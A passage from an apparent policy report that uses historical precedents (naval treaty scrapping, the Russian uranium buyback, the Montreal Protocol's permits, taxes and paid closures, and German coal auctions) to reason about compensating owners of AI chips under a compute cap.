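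Hughes's $330 million is a poor measure of the loss. It covered all 15 ships, including the two that became carriers and the two that the United States finished. The 11 scrapped ships would have cost an average of $42 million each if completed. Even if Hughes's total included the full cost of two such ships and a third of the cost of two more, the four surviving ships would account for only $112 million of it. Adding the $154 million spent on the scrapped ships gives $266 million, which leaves more than $60 million unexplained. Some of that may have paid for guns and materials that the Navy could use elsewhere. Governments tend to announce their losses in round numbers, and a compensation fund would have to check them.

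Private firms could claim compensation for broken contracts. In July 1922, Congress authorized the president to cancel contracts for the scrapped ships and to settle claims "upon a fair and equitable basis". Hoopes & Townsend, for example, had agreed in 1921 to supply 186,000 pounds of rivets for $25,110. The Navy told the firm to wait, then cancelled the order in April 1923 with most of the rivets undelivered, and offered it about $4,350.

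The company took three quarters of that and sued, because the offer included nothing for lost profits. Judge Moss (1928) explained for the Court of Claims that Congress could cancel the contract but couldn't set the compensation itself. The court awarded the company another $10,690, including $9,603 for lost profit. In total, the company received about $13,950, or two thirds of the price of the rivets it no longer had to deliver.

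Congress also paid suppliers for delays on ships the treaty allowed the Navy to finish. A 1923 law covered the extra expenses of suppliers whose deliveries or payments the Navy had postponed, according to U.S. Congress (1923). In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in December 1921 about compensation for shipbuilders who stood to lose money on the four suspended battlecruisers, as Hansard (1921) records. Another wanted the government to spend the money on other work for the shipbuilding districts, where many people were unemployed.

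Under the 1922 treaty, each government dealt only with its own suppliers. This was possible because the navies owned the ships, so no private owner could claim the value of a finished battleship. Contractors could not sue over orders they had only hoped to get. Private companies own most AI chips, so an agreement that copied the treaty would leave out the owners with the largest losses.

### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

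The uranium deal covered an asset that Russia could sell. About 90% of the uranium in a nuclear weapon is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Power reactors need only 4–5%, so diluted weapons uranium makes good fuel. The Soviet Union had produced more than 1,000 tonnes of weapons uranium, and when it broke up, American officials feared that some would end up with terrorists or hostile states.

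In October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff proposed in the New York Times that the United States buy the uranium from Soviet weapons. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993, later known as Megatons to Megawatts. Under it, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of the uranium over 20 years and ship the resulting fuel to the United States. The Russian government decided it could spare this much and kept the rest.

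*Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) is an inside account from the State Department. USEC, a company the American government owned at first, bought the fuel from Tenex, a Russian state company, and resold it to power companies. The first contract set the price at $82.10 per separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort of separating uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238. In a normal year, Russia diluted 30 tonnes of weapons uranium into 915 tonnes of fuel containing 5.5 million SWU, for which it received about $450 million. All 500 tonnes of weapons uranium contained about 92 million SWU, so the enrichment was worth about $7.5 billion at the starting price.

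The governments had to change the price rule twice. In 1996, USEC and Tenex agreed on prices for 1997 to 2001 that rose with American inflation, reaching about $90 in 2001. Market prices fell in the meantime, and USEC was paying Russia more than it could charge on new sales. From 2003, the price followed an index of market prices, less a discount, averaged over three years. If the market price dropped from $100 to $70 in one year, the average would fall only to $90. Another clause allowed adjustments so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion by the end of the program.

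Russia did much better than that. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that American energy secretary Ernest Moniz put Russia's total revenue at about $17 billion. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by USEC's successor Centrus, calls it an $8 billion program, but that leaves out the natural uranium, for which Russia had a separate claim. In an earlier fact sheet, posted by the nuclear professionals' group NAYGN, USEC expected about $8 billion for enrichment and $12 billion with the natural uranium included. If the enrichment brought in what USEC expected, the natural uranium earned Russia about $9 billion instead of the expected $4 billion. Uranium prices had risen steeply in the 2000s.

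Centrus also describes the program as free for taxpayers, which is mostly true because power companies paid for fuel they would have needed anyway. But Congress had to spend $325 million in 1999 to rescue the deal. The program also wasted a lot of enrichment work. To meet the technical standards for reactor fuel, Russia had to dilute the weapons uranium with specially enriched material. Producing that material used about 4 million separative work units (SWU) a year, to deliver 5.5 million. Timbie points out that this makes sense only as a way to get rid of weapons uranium.

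### Ukraine's price for its warheads

About 1,900 of the Soviet Union's strategic warheads were in Ukraine when it became independent. Ukraine agreed in principle to send them to Russia for dismantling, but wanted to be paid for the uranium inside. The United States refused to let USEC sign the purchase contract until Russia and Ukraine had settled the matter, so Russia couldn't start earning money from its own uranium before then.

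The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on January 14, 1994, and USEC and Tenex signed their contract the same day. Russia would send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power plants in return for the warheads. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to finance the fuel, and Russia repaid it in later uranium deliveries. In letters that accompanied the statement, Russia also agreed to cancel part of Ukraine's oil and gas debt as payment for the shorter-range nuclear weapons that Ukraine had handed over in 1992.

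The advance works out at about $84,000 per warhead. Centrus equates the 500 tonnes with 20,000 warheads, which makes the enrichment in one warhead's uranium worth about $380,000 at the starting price. Ukraine could hardly expect the full amount, since Russia had to dismantle the weapons and dilute the uranium, but the offer still doesn't look generous. Timbie considers the payment crucial to Ukraine's decision, along with American help in dismantling its nuclear forces and promises about its security. Russia broke those promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine received the fuel in the 1990s and had burned it long before 2014.

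### Opposition in the buying country

The most stubborn opposition to the uranium deal came from American companies. In the last months of the Soviet Union, its nuclear ministry sold uranium in the United States at prices up to 70% below those of American producers. The producers and the union at the American enrichment plants filed a trade complaint in November 1991. In June 1992, the Commerce Department required importers to post a deposit of 116% of the uranium's value, which in practice shut Russia out of the market.

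A settlement that October exempted the enrichment part of the fuel, provided it came from weapons, but not the natural uranium. Power companies usually buy natural uranium from a mine and pay someone else to enrich it. When USEC gave them Russian fuel instead, the natural uranium they had sent USEC was left over. Russia was supposed to be paid for it when somebody used or sold it, but the trade rules prevented its sale and USEC had no need for it. So from 1995 Russia received only two thirds of the value of what it shipped.

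The dispute lasted until 1999, even though American uranium mining at the time employed fewer than 1,200 people and supplied less than a tenth of the country's needs. Timbie argues that it lasted so long because the deal benefited the whole population while the costs fell on a few companies and workers, who had trade law and their elected representatives on their side. In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the leftover uranium and let it sell gradually increasing amounts in the United States. Three Western companies agreed in June 1998 to buy most of it, but backed out within a month.

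They backed out because the American government was selling USEC to private investors. Companies considering a bid discovered that USEC planned to sell large stocks of uranium it had received from the Department of Energy, which would push prices down. By the end of 1998, Russia's deliveries were 9 tonnes behind schedule, partly because Russian law forbade exports without a contract for payment.

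The two governments settled the dispute in March 1999. The United States paid $325 million for the natural uranium from the previous two years and agreed to keep it, along with some of its own, off the market for ten years. The Western companies got an option to buy later deliveries, and Russia could take back whatever they didn't buy. The settlement protected the producers from a flood of cheap uranium and gave Russia either money or uranium for every shipment.

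USEC's own interests also caused trouble, because it sold enrichment from its own plants and Russian fuel competed with its products. When market prices fell in 1999, the newly private company asked the government for compensation. It dropped the request after the government began interviewing possible replacements. It closed its Ohio plant soon afterwards, and the job losses became an issue in the 2000 presidential election. By then, USEC depended on Russia for half of the enrichment it sold.

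An unrelated debt also stopped the shipments in May 2000. Noga, a Swiss trading company, had won an arbitration award against Russia and went to American courts to collect it. Russia halted deliveries because it feared that Noga would seize its payments and uranium. They resumed after President Clinton issued an order protecting those assets from creditors. According to the GAO, the American government's auditor, deliveries had been delayed five times by October 2000. By then USEC had paid about $1.6 billion for fuel from 103 tonnes of weapons uranium.

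### Checking what the money bought

Russia also had a large commercial enrichment industry, and its ordinary reactor fuel would have looked much the same as fuel made from warheads. If Russia had shipped ordinary fuel instead, the United States would have spent billions without removing any weapons uranium.

American inspectors visited the four Russian plants that processed the uranium. They watched workers cut weapons metal into chips, burn it to an oxide and turn it into a gas for dilution. At two of the three plants that diluted the gas, American instruments on the outside of the pipes continuously measured its flow and enrichment without interrupting production. Russian inspectors had similar rights at USEC's plant and at five American fuel factories, so that Russia could confirm that its uranium was used for peaceful purposes.

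The checks covered only the uranium Russia chose to sell. They could show that a given shipment came from weapons uranium, but the agreement put no limit on how much Russia kept. A buyback of chips would have the same weakness unless governments also counted the chips owners didn't sell.

Russia delivered the last of the 500 tonnes in 2013. Timbie had hoped a second agreement would cover another 500, and suggested that Russia might earn more by selling directly to American power companies. But Russia declined to extend the program. A spokesman for Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, told The Moscow Times that no other country had diluted 500 tonnes and asked, "Why should we do even more?" The United States had diluted just over 140 tonnes of its own.

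## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals: free permits, a windfall tax and paid factory closures

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for a falling cap on private assets, as opposed to government-owned warships and warheads. A few companies and states owned most of the factories it affected, and the limit on the main chemicals it targeted has reached zero. American producers received free permits and then paid a tax on what they sold, while factories in China, India and Russia received money to close.

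### A limit that fell to zero

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists discovered a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later the United States and 22 other countries signed the treaty, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. (The EPA is the American Environmental Protection Agency.)

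At first the treaty would only have halved CFC production. Countries were to freeze output at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% by mid-1994 and by 50% by mid-1999 (Hembra 1989, *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Senate testimony). In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000. President George H. W. Bush later brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010.

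Resources for the Future's *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* explains that the treaty limits production and trade because governments can monitor these more easily than emissions. The treaty also weights each chemical by the damage it does. A pound of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as much as ten pounds of CFC-12, the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners. Companies could switch between chemicals in the same group if the weighted total didn't rise. A quota in H100-equivalents would work similarly, but it would measure a chip's speed rather than the harm somebody could do with it.

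The schedule was also easier to set than one for compute would be, because a pound of CFC-12 does the same damage every year. Governments tightened the treaty only because they learned the ozone layer was more damaged than they had thought.

### How free permits can enrich the people who hold them

In August 1988, the EPA gave American companies free production and import rights in proportion to what they had produced and imported in 1986. Many carbon markets used the same approach, called grandfathering, in their early years. The EPA considered an auction and a fee but, according to Hembra, it preferred free permits because they were clearly lawful and there were few companies to deal with. Only seven American companies made CFCs or halons.

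The EPA estimated that the permits could let these companies gain $7.2 billion from higher prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont, the world's largest producer, replied that it expected no windfall.

To see where the money would come from, suppose the industry makes 100 million pounds a year at a cost of 50 cents a pound and sells them for 70 cents. Demand has an elasticity of 1, so customers spend $70 million a year whatever the price, until it reaches $3.50 a pound and they switch to a substitute.

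| Permitted output, million pounds | Price per pound | Revenue | Production cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.70 | $70m | $50m | $20m |
| 80 | $0.88 | $70m | $40m | $30m |
| 50 | $1.40 | $70m | $25m | $45m |
| 20 | $3.50 | $70m | $10m | $60m |
| 10 | $3.50 | $35m | $5m | $30m |
| 0 | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Profit triples while output falls by four fifths, and it is still above its starting level when output is down to a tenth of what it was. The producers couldn't have agreed on these cuts among themselves without breaking antitrust law. If demand had an elasticity of 2, halving output would raise profit only to about $24.5 million. But CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so demand for them probably wasn't that sensitive to their price.

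The example also shows why the EPA worried that producers would be slow to introduce substitutes. If someone introduced a substitute at $1.40 instead of $3.50, profit on 20 million pounds of the old product would drop from $60 million to $18 million. A company that made both would have to weigh sales of the new product against the scarcity profits it was earning on the old one.

### The 1989 tax

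The EPA wanted to recover the windfall, but its legal authority to do so was doubtful. A court might decide that a fee or an auction amounted to a tax, which normally only Congress can impose. If the EPA replaced its permits with an auction and a court then struck it down, the United States might fail to comply with the treaty. Hembra therefore advised the Senate that legislation would be safer.

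Congress passed a tax in 1989 and it took effect on January 1, 1990, according to Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. The base rate was $1.37 a pound for the first two years, about twice the price of the product itself by the reckoning of ILSR, an American research group that favors local economies. For most chemicals, the tax was the base rate multiplied by the treaty's damage weight. The later rates and revenue come from the same article and from Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*:

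| Year | Base rate per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580m |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757m |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612m |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515m |

After 1995, the law added another 45 cents each year. The revenue for these four years comes to about $2.5 billion, or a third of the windfall the EPA had predicted. The comparison is rough because the EPA's prediction assumed a 50% cut, and Congress soon chose a ban.

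Boroshok explains that the limit on production raises the price with or without a tax, so the tax takes money that producers would otherwise have kept. This is true as long as the tax is no larger than the profit margin. In the example above, when the industry may make 50 million pounds, a tax of 50 cents a pound would bring in $25 million and return profit to its original $20 million, and customers would still pay $1.40. But a tax of $1.37 would exceed the whole profit margin. Producers would have to charge at least $1.87, and sales would fall to about 37 million pounds. The tax would then be holding output well below the limit, so the permits would be worth nothing.

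The tax may have sped up the phase-out. Businesses reported selling or using 375 million pounds of taxed chemicals in 1993 and only 135 million in 1995, and output fell faster than the treaty required. Boroshok credits the tax, the stricter deadline in American law and the industry's development of substitutes, but their effects are hard to separate.

Congress also taxed imported goods made with these chemicals. Computers and other electronics accounted for most of the revenue from this import tax, because factories cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. Without it, American electronics companies would have paid a tax on their solvent that their foreign competitors did not.

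Congress did less about stockpiles. Companies built them up before production ended, and by the deadline they held an estimated 90 to 150 million pounds, which retailed for $28 to $40 a pound. At those prices the stocks were worth between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, as much as the tax had raised in four years or more. Each January owners paid only the increase in the tax rate, which was $1 a pound in 1994 and 1995. Demand was strong because owners had converted only about 5,000 of some 90 million car air conditioners to a substitute.

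So whoever held CFCs when production stopped could do very well, as the owners of permitted chips might under a stock cap.

### Paying factories to close

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries little reason to join. They pointed out that industrial countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. But developing countries' use was growing fast, and the treaty would have failed without them. In London in 1990, industrial countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

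By December 2025 the Fund had authorized $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*. Much of this went to companies that used the chemicals and needed new equipment, but the Fund also paid producers to stop making them.

India's CFC producers were to receive compensation from an $82 million grant spread over ten years, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000). To receive it, they had to keep production below ceilings that fell each year, as edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* reported. A producer that took the early payments but didn't cut production would have lost the later ones.

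China had the most factories. It closed 31 plants making CFCs or halons with the Fund's support, then shut five of the last six on July 1, 2007, two and a half years early, according to Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert a global health catastrophe* (2007). The World Bank managed the closures as part of a larger project. Its *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ* lists a total of $350 million, which also covered other chemicals, so closing the CFC plants alone cost less.

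By then China had also become the largest producer of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products because they do much less damage to ozone. They still do some damage, so the treaty requires their phase-out too. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. Governments that had paid to close CFC factories now had to pay again to close the factories making the replacements. A compute agreement could have the same problem if it paid owners to retire one type of chip but left them free to invest in another that the next round of limits would cover.

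China received $95 million in the first stage of the HCFC deal, in return for verified yearly reductions, according to the World Bank (2013). Five production lines soon closed. They had been making 58,864 tons a year and had capacity for 88,000, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). If the $95 million bought only these closures, the price was about $1,600 per ton of yearly output, or $1,080 per ton of capacity.

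A third of that capacity was idle, and the agreement covers idle lines elsewhere in China too. Paying to close idle lines is useful because their owners could otherwise start them up as soon as closures elsewhere raised the price. China also had to dismantle lines that made HCFCs only for uses the treaty restricts. Funded plants may not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty allows. Otherwise a factory could have taken the money, kept its equipment and secretly resumed sales to its old customers.

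Russia needed a separate arrangement because the treaty counted it as an industrial country, which made it ineligible for the Multilateral Fund. In October 1998, ten donor countries promised $19 million to close its CFC and halon plants by 2000, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Most of the money went to seven enterprises with a combined capacity of about 140,000 tonnes a year, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*.

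The companies were paid only after inspectors confirmed that the plants had shut, and the World Bank was to keep monitoring them for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

The donors paid $29 million, or at most $210 per tonne of capacity. The GEF gives nearly the same figure, 20 cents a kilogram ($200 per tonne), and calls it remarkably good value. But a World Bank document shows that Russian production had already fallen from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, so the donors paid about $2,400 per tonne of 1998 output, more than eleven times as much. They mainly bought an assurance that the idle plants would never restart, which was probably worth having because Russia had about half of the world's capacity.

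Paid closures didn't end all production. In 2018, atmospheric scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, even though production should have stopped. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Inspectors visiting closed factories won't find new ones that nobody has declared. Scientists detected the CFC-11 production by measuring the air, but hidden chips give off nothing comparable.

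Records of HCFC production and use don't match exactly either. Between 2014 and 2024, developing countries reported making 19,976 tonnes more than they used, weighted by damage to ozone, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The agency, a campaign group, calculates that the surplus could meet 1.7 years of permitted demand. Some of it may be in storage.

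### When destroying waste pays better than selling the product

Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce waste HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that they can burn cheaply. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for burning it and sell them to industrial countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

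Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 15 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, a rate of 1.5%. Burning this waste earns 175,500 credits, worth $1.76 million at $10 each. If the factory runs the process less carefully and the waste rate rises to 3%, the credits are worth $3.51 million. The refrigerant itself might sell for $1 million or $2 million. The organizers saw this danger and limited credits according to each plant's past production, but operators could still aim for the limit.

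Many plants adjusted their production to earn more credits, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), which used the plants' own filings. At several plants, yearly refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas earlier output had been lower or more variable. Two plants produced waste HFC-23 at a lower rate when they couldn't claim credits, and the rate rose again when they could. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it.

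Both findings rest on data that the projects had to report, so they aren't fully independent. A factory might run at its credit limit because demand for refrigerant was strong, but it's much harder to think of an innocent reason for the waste rate to rise and fall with the credits.

The same thing happened in Russia, under a different part of the Kyoto Protocol. Waste gases increased dramatically at two plants, in Perm and the Kirov region, after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The article reports on a paper by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015), which points out that income from such credits can far exceed the cost of destroying the gas.

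Starting in 2013, the European Union, the largest buyer of HFC-23 credits, barred them from its carbon market. That ended the incentive to produce extra waste, but it also removed the factories' main reason to burn the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency notes that the Montreal Protocol now requires them to control it. A buyback that paid more for each destroyed chip than the chip cost to make would similarly encourage chip factories to produce extra chips for destruction, for as long as the factories stayed open.

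### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont spent more than a decade arguing against limits on CFCs. In September 1986 it came out in support of an international limit, a year before the Montreal Protocol and four years before the Multilateral Fund.

Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) gives the most detailed explanation, arguing that CFCs had stopped being a good business. American consumers turned against aerosol cans in the 1970s, and the government then banned most CFC aerosols, which left the industry with too many factories. Prices barely kept up with inflation for more than ten years. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

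DuPont had looked for CFC substitutes but stopped in the early 1980s. The substitutes cost more to make, so no customer would buy them while CFCs were on sale. In its 1986 *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues*, the company complained that neither the market nor the government had provided the incentives to commercialize them. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create those incentives. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs and expected few competitors to be able to make them.

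DuPont's other reason for supporting a treaty was fear of a stricter alternative. After the discovery of the ozone hole, an industry lobbyist and a DuPont manager concluded that strict American rules were coming anyway. The EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. A treaty that halved production by the end of the century was milder and would also bind European competitors. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the terms wouldn't favor the Europeans.

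DuPont says it followed the science. In March 1988, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week the company promised to stop making CFCs entirely. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may well be true, but the company had already had two years to consider them. The science also mattered to the earlier decision, because DuPont's scientists had calculated in 1986 that growing CFC production would do serious harm, although nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole.

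Another account is that DuPont already had the replacements. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that DuPont patented a process for the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 other patents around the time of the treaty. The historian Ted Parson calls it a mistake to think alternatives were readily available. He told Grist (*No, ozone regulations were not easy*, 2011) that the main companies thought each one had serious problems and would need ten years of research.

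The two accounts can be reconciled. DuPont knew which molecules might work, but it had no product to sell. In May 1989, Hembra reported that toxicity data on the substitutes was still incomplete and that some tests would take three or four years. No substitute matched halon in fire extinguishers. Most of the large investments he lists came after the treaty. DuPont spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988, and the British company ICI planned to open a $50 million American plant by 1992. In 1986, the companies were betting that substitutes would be ready within about five years and that regulation would create customers for them.

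Some critics offer a simpler motive. Greenpeace's report *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN's environment program, as saying that the industry supported the treaty because its patents had run out. DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, and the dates support their denial. General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, so the original patents must have expired decades before 1986.

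Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of DuPont's decisions, sees all of the company's positions as attempts to create value for shareholders. That fits both its early opposition and its later lobbying for stricter rules. By 1991, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

The plan worked less well than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water or found ways to avoid cleaning them, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed CFCs and set an end date for HCFCs, which DuPont had been counting on to meet up to 40% of the former demand for CFCs. By 2015 China and India were making half of the world's hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of substitutes, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy institute. A company that accepts a cap because it hopes to sell substitutes may find, after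 it has consented, that the sales fall short.

### What persuaded the American government

The American government had its own reasons to support the treaty. The EPA had proposed wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration lost interest until the ozone hole made the news. The EPA later estimated that the cuts would cost up to $40 billion over a century and prevent 3.7 million deaths from skin cancer by 2075, the Los Angeles Times reported. That is at most about $11,000 per life saved. The estimate rests on guesses about chemistry and technology many decades ahead, but most economists would still have considered the treaty reasonable at a hundred times the cost.

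The United States had also given up most CFC aerosols already. Under a treaty, other countries would have to do what American companies had done alone at some cost, so commercial interest and public health both favored one. Falkner (2005) examines whether companies came to dominate the ozone negotiations. DuPont had a lot of influence, but it didn't get the timetable it wanted. Companies could make an agreement easier to reach, but they couldn't stop governments from tightening it once everybody knew that substitutes would work.

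### Substitutes did more than payments

The largest producers agreed in 1987 without being offered any payment, so compensation can't explain their decision. The free permits came a year later, and the tax took back at least part of their value. The prospect of selling substitutes was a large part of DuPont's reason for agreeing, and the threat of American regulation was much of the rest. That threat would have been weaker if regulation had meant that customers had to go without refrigerators.

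Money mattered more for developing countries. They wouldn't accept a full phase-out without it, and China and India joined only after the Multilateral Fund existed. They also asked for access to the new technology. Industrial countries promised to help with that but refused to make companies license it. In Russia, production had already fallen by 90% before any factory was paid to close, and the payments made the closures faster and permanent.

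The payments were also small. The total the Multilateral Fund authorized in 35 years is about 1% of the $360–410 billion in equipment that the stock cap in the earlier example would strand at five American companies. The Fund could spend so little because chemical companies had substitutes, which let manufacturers keep making refrigerators and air conditioners.

How well this carries over to AI depends on the kind of cap. Under a training-run cap, serving existing models is a partial substitute, though less profitable than DuPont expected its substitutes to be. A stock cap would leave Nvidia with nothing to sell in place of the chips, so governments would have to rely much more on money or pressure.

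## Coal plants closed with and without payment, and what owners can claim in law

Like a data center, a coal power station ties up a lot of money in one site, and its owner expects to run it for years. The Netherlands set an end date for coal power in December 2019, and Germany did the same the following summer. Germany promised its plant owners about €5 billion, while the Netherlands mostly gave owners time before the end date rather than money.

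### Germany's closure auctions

German power stations burn hard coal, which they buy on the world market, and lignite, a soft brown coal that they burn near the mine because it contains too little energy to be worth shipping far. The government held reverse auctions for hard-coal and small lignite plants. Owners submitted sealed bids stating the price per megawatt of capacity at which they would stop burning coal, and the winners received what they had bid. A winner could keep the site and convert the plant to gas or biomass.

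Owners had two reasons not to wait. The government lowered the highest permitted bid over time, from €165,000 per megawatt in 2020 to €89,000 in 2023. From the fifth round, if the bids fell short of the target, the regulator would order the oldest plants to stop burning coal without payment, according to Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*. The results below come from Green Planet Energy's *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023) for the first six rounds and from the network regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), for the seventh:

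| Round | Highest permitted bid per MW | Capacity sought, MW | Capacity bought, MW | Winning bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | €165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047–150,000 |
| January 2021 | €155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €0–59,000 |
| April 2021 | €155,000 | 2,481 | 2,132 | €0–155,000 |
| October 2021 | €116,000 | 433 | 533 | €75,000–116,000 |
| March 2022 | €107,000 | 1,223 | 1,016 | €0–107,000 |
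| August 2022 | €98,000 | 699 | 472 | €98,000 |
| June 2023 | €89,000 | 542 | 280 | €45,000–85,200 |

The price depended more on competition than on the ceiling. In the second round, so many owners wanted to sell that no winning bid exceeded €59,000. In the third, the government sought more capacity than owners offered, and some received the full €155,000. The average winning bid in that round was €102,799, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021), compared with €66,259 in the first. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, argue that auctions reveal the true cost of closure better than negotiations do if there are enough bidders. By 2022 there were too few bidders. Electricity prices had soared, and the ceilings were too low to attract owners, as Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*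 points out.

The first five rounds of Germany's coal phase-out auctions cost about €700 million for 10 gigawatts, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023), which summarizes a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen. Based on the winning bids, the last two rounds added €59 million to €70 million, for an overall average of about €71,000 per megawatt.

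The regulator carried out the threat of unpaid closure against three plants with a combined capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, ordering them to stop burning coal. One was HLB7, a plant of nearly 780 megawatts owned by the utility EnBW, which had to stop to make up the 262-megawatt shortfall left by the last auction. EnBW got 30 months' notice. If it had won in that auction at the maximum price, it would have received about €69 million.

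### Plants that might have closed anyway

Some owners won with bids of zero, agreeing to give up coal without payment. Their plants can't have been worth much to them. Older plants faced growing competition from wind and solar power, and the price of a European permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from about €15 in mid-2018 to more than €80 by early 2022.

The auctions may have kept a few plants open longer. Suppose a plant was losing €20,000 per megawatt a year. Its owner could run it for two more years, collect the first round's average price and still make a net gain of €26,000 per megawatt. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have done this, but they consider it risky and doubt that it was typical. They had no access to individual owners' accounts, so nobody can say how much of the €700 million was paid for closures that would have happened anyway.

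Germany also closed some of its newest plants first. The regulator ranked bids by their price per tonne of yearly emissions, which favoured modern plants because they run for more hours and so emit more in a year. For example, a new plant that asked for €120,000 and emitted 4,000 tonnes per megawatt would score €30, and would beat an old plant that asked for €80,000, emitted 2,000 tonnes and scored €40. About half of the capacity bought in the first round came from three units that had opened in 2014 or 2015. Older plants then ran more, and Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen estimate that this made the remaining coal plants about 2% more carbon-intensive during the energy crisis of 2022. Two plants that had already won payments, Heyden and Mehrum, temporarily went back to selling electricity that year. Paying to retire an asset doesn't guarantee that it stays retired if the government leaves it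 standing and later needs it.

### The negotiated price of lignite

The government negotiated the closure of the large lignite plants rather than holding an auction, because RWE and LEAG owned about 90% of the capacity and closing a plant also meant closing or shrinking the mine that fed it. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. Green Planet Energy, a green electricity supplier that made submissions in the European case about these payments, puts the cost at about €253,000 per megawatt, 3.5 to 4 times the cost in the first five auctions.

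The economics ministry had based the sums on lost profits. It revealed its formula only after Greenpeace filed an information request:

Payment = (power price × 1.075 − running costs − carbon costs) × hours per year × years × capacity

For plants closing by the end of 2022, the ministry assumed that electricity would sell for €41.01 per megawatt-hour, and added 7.5% for gains from skillful trading. It assumed that producing a megawatt-hour would cost €7.29 plus about €19.50 for carbon permits, which leaves a profit of about €17.30. Over four years at 6,316 hours a year, that comes to about €438,000 per megawatt of capacity.

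The result depends almost entirely on the prices. Here is the same formula with the average prices of the next three years, on the crude assumption that each year's prices would have lasted for four years:

| Prices used | Electricity per MWh | Carbon per tonne | Lost profit per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's | €41.01 | €16.62 | €438,000 |
| 2020 average | €30.50 | €25 | −€96,000 |
| 2021 average | €96.80 | €53 | €876,000 |
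| 2022 average | €235.40 | €81 | €3.8 million |

In 2020, a plant like this would have had a negative value. Two years later, its owner could have claimed nearly nine times what the ministry had assumed. Rents for AI chips could swing similarly, so a fund that paid for lost profits would have to decide in advance which date's prices to use.

### Did Germany pay too much?

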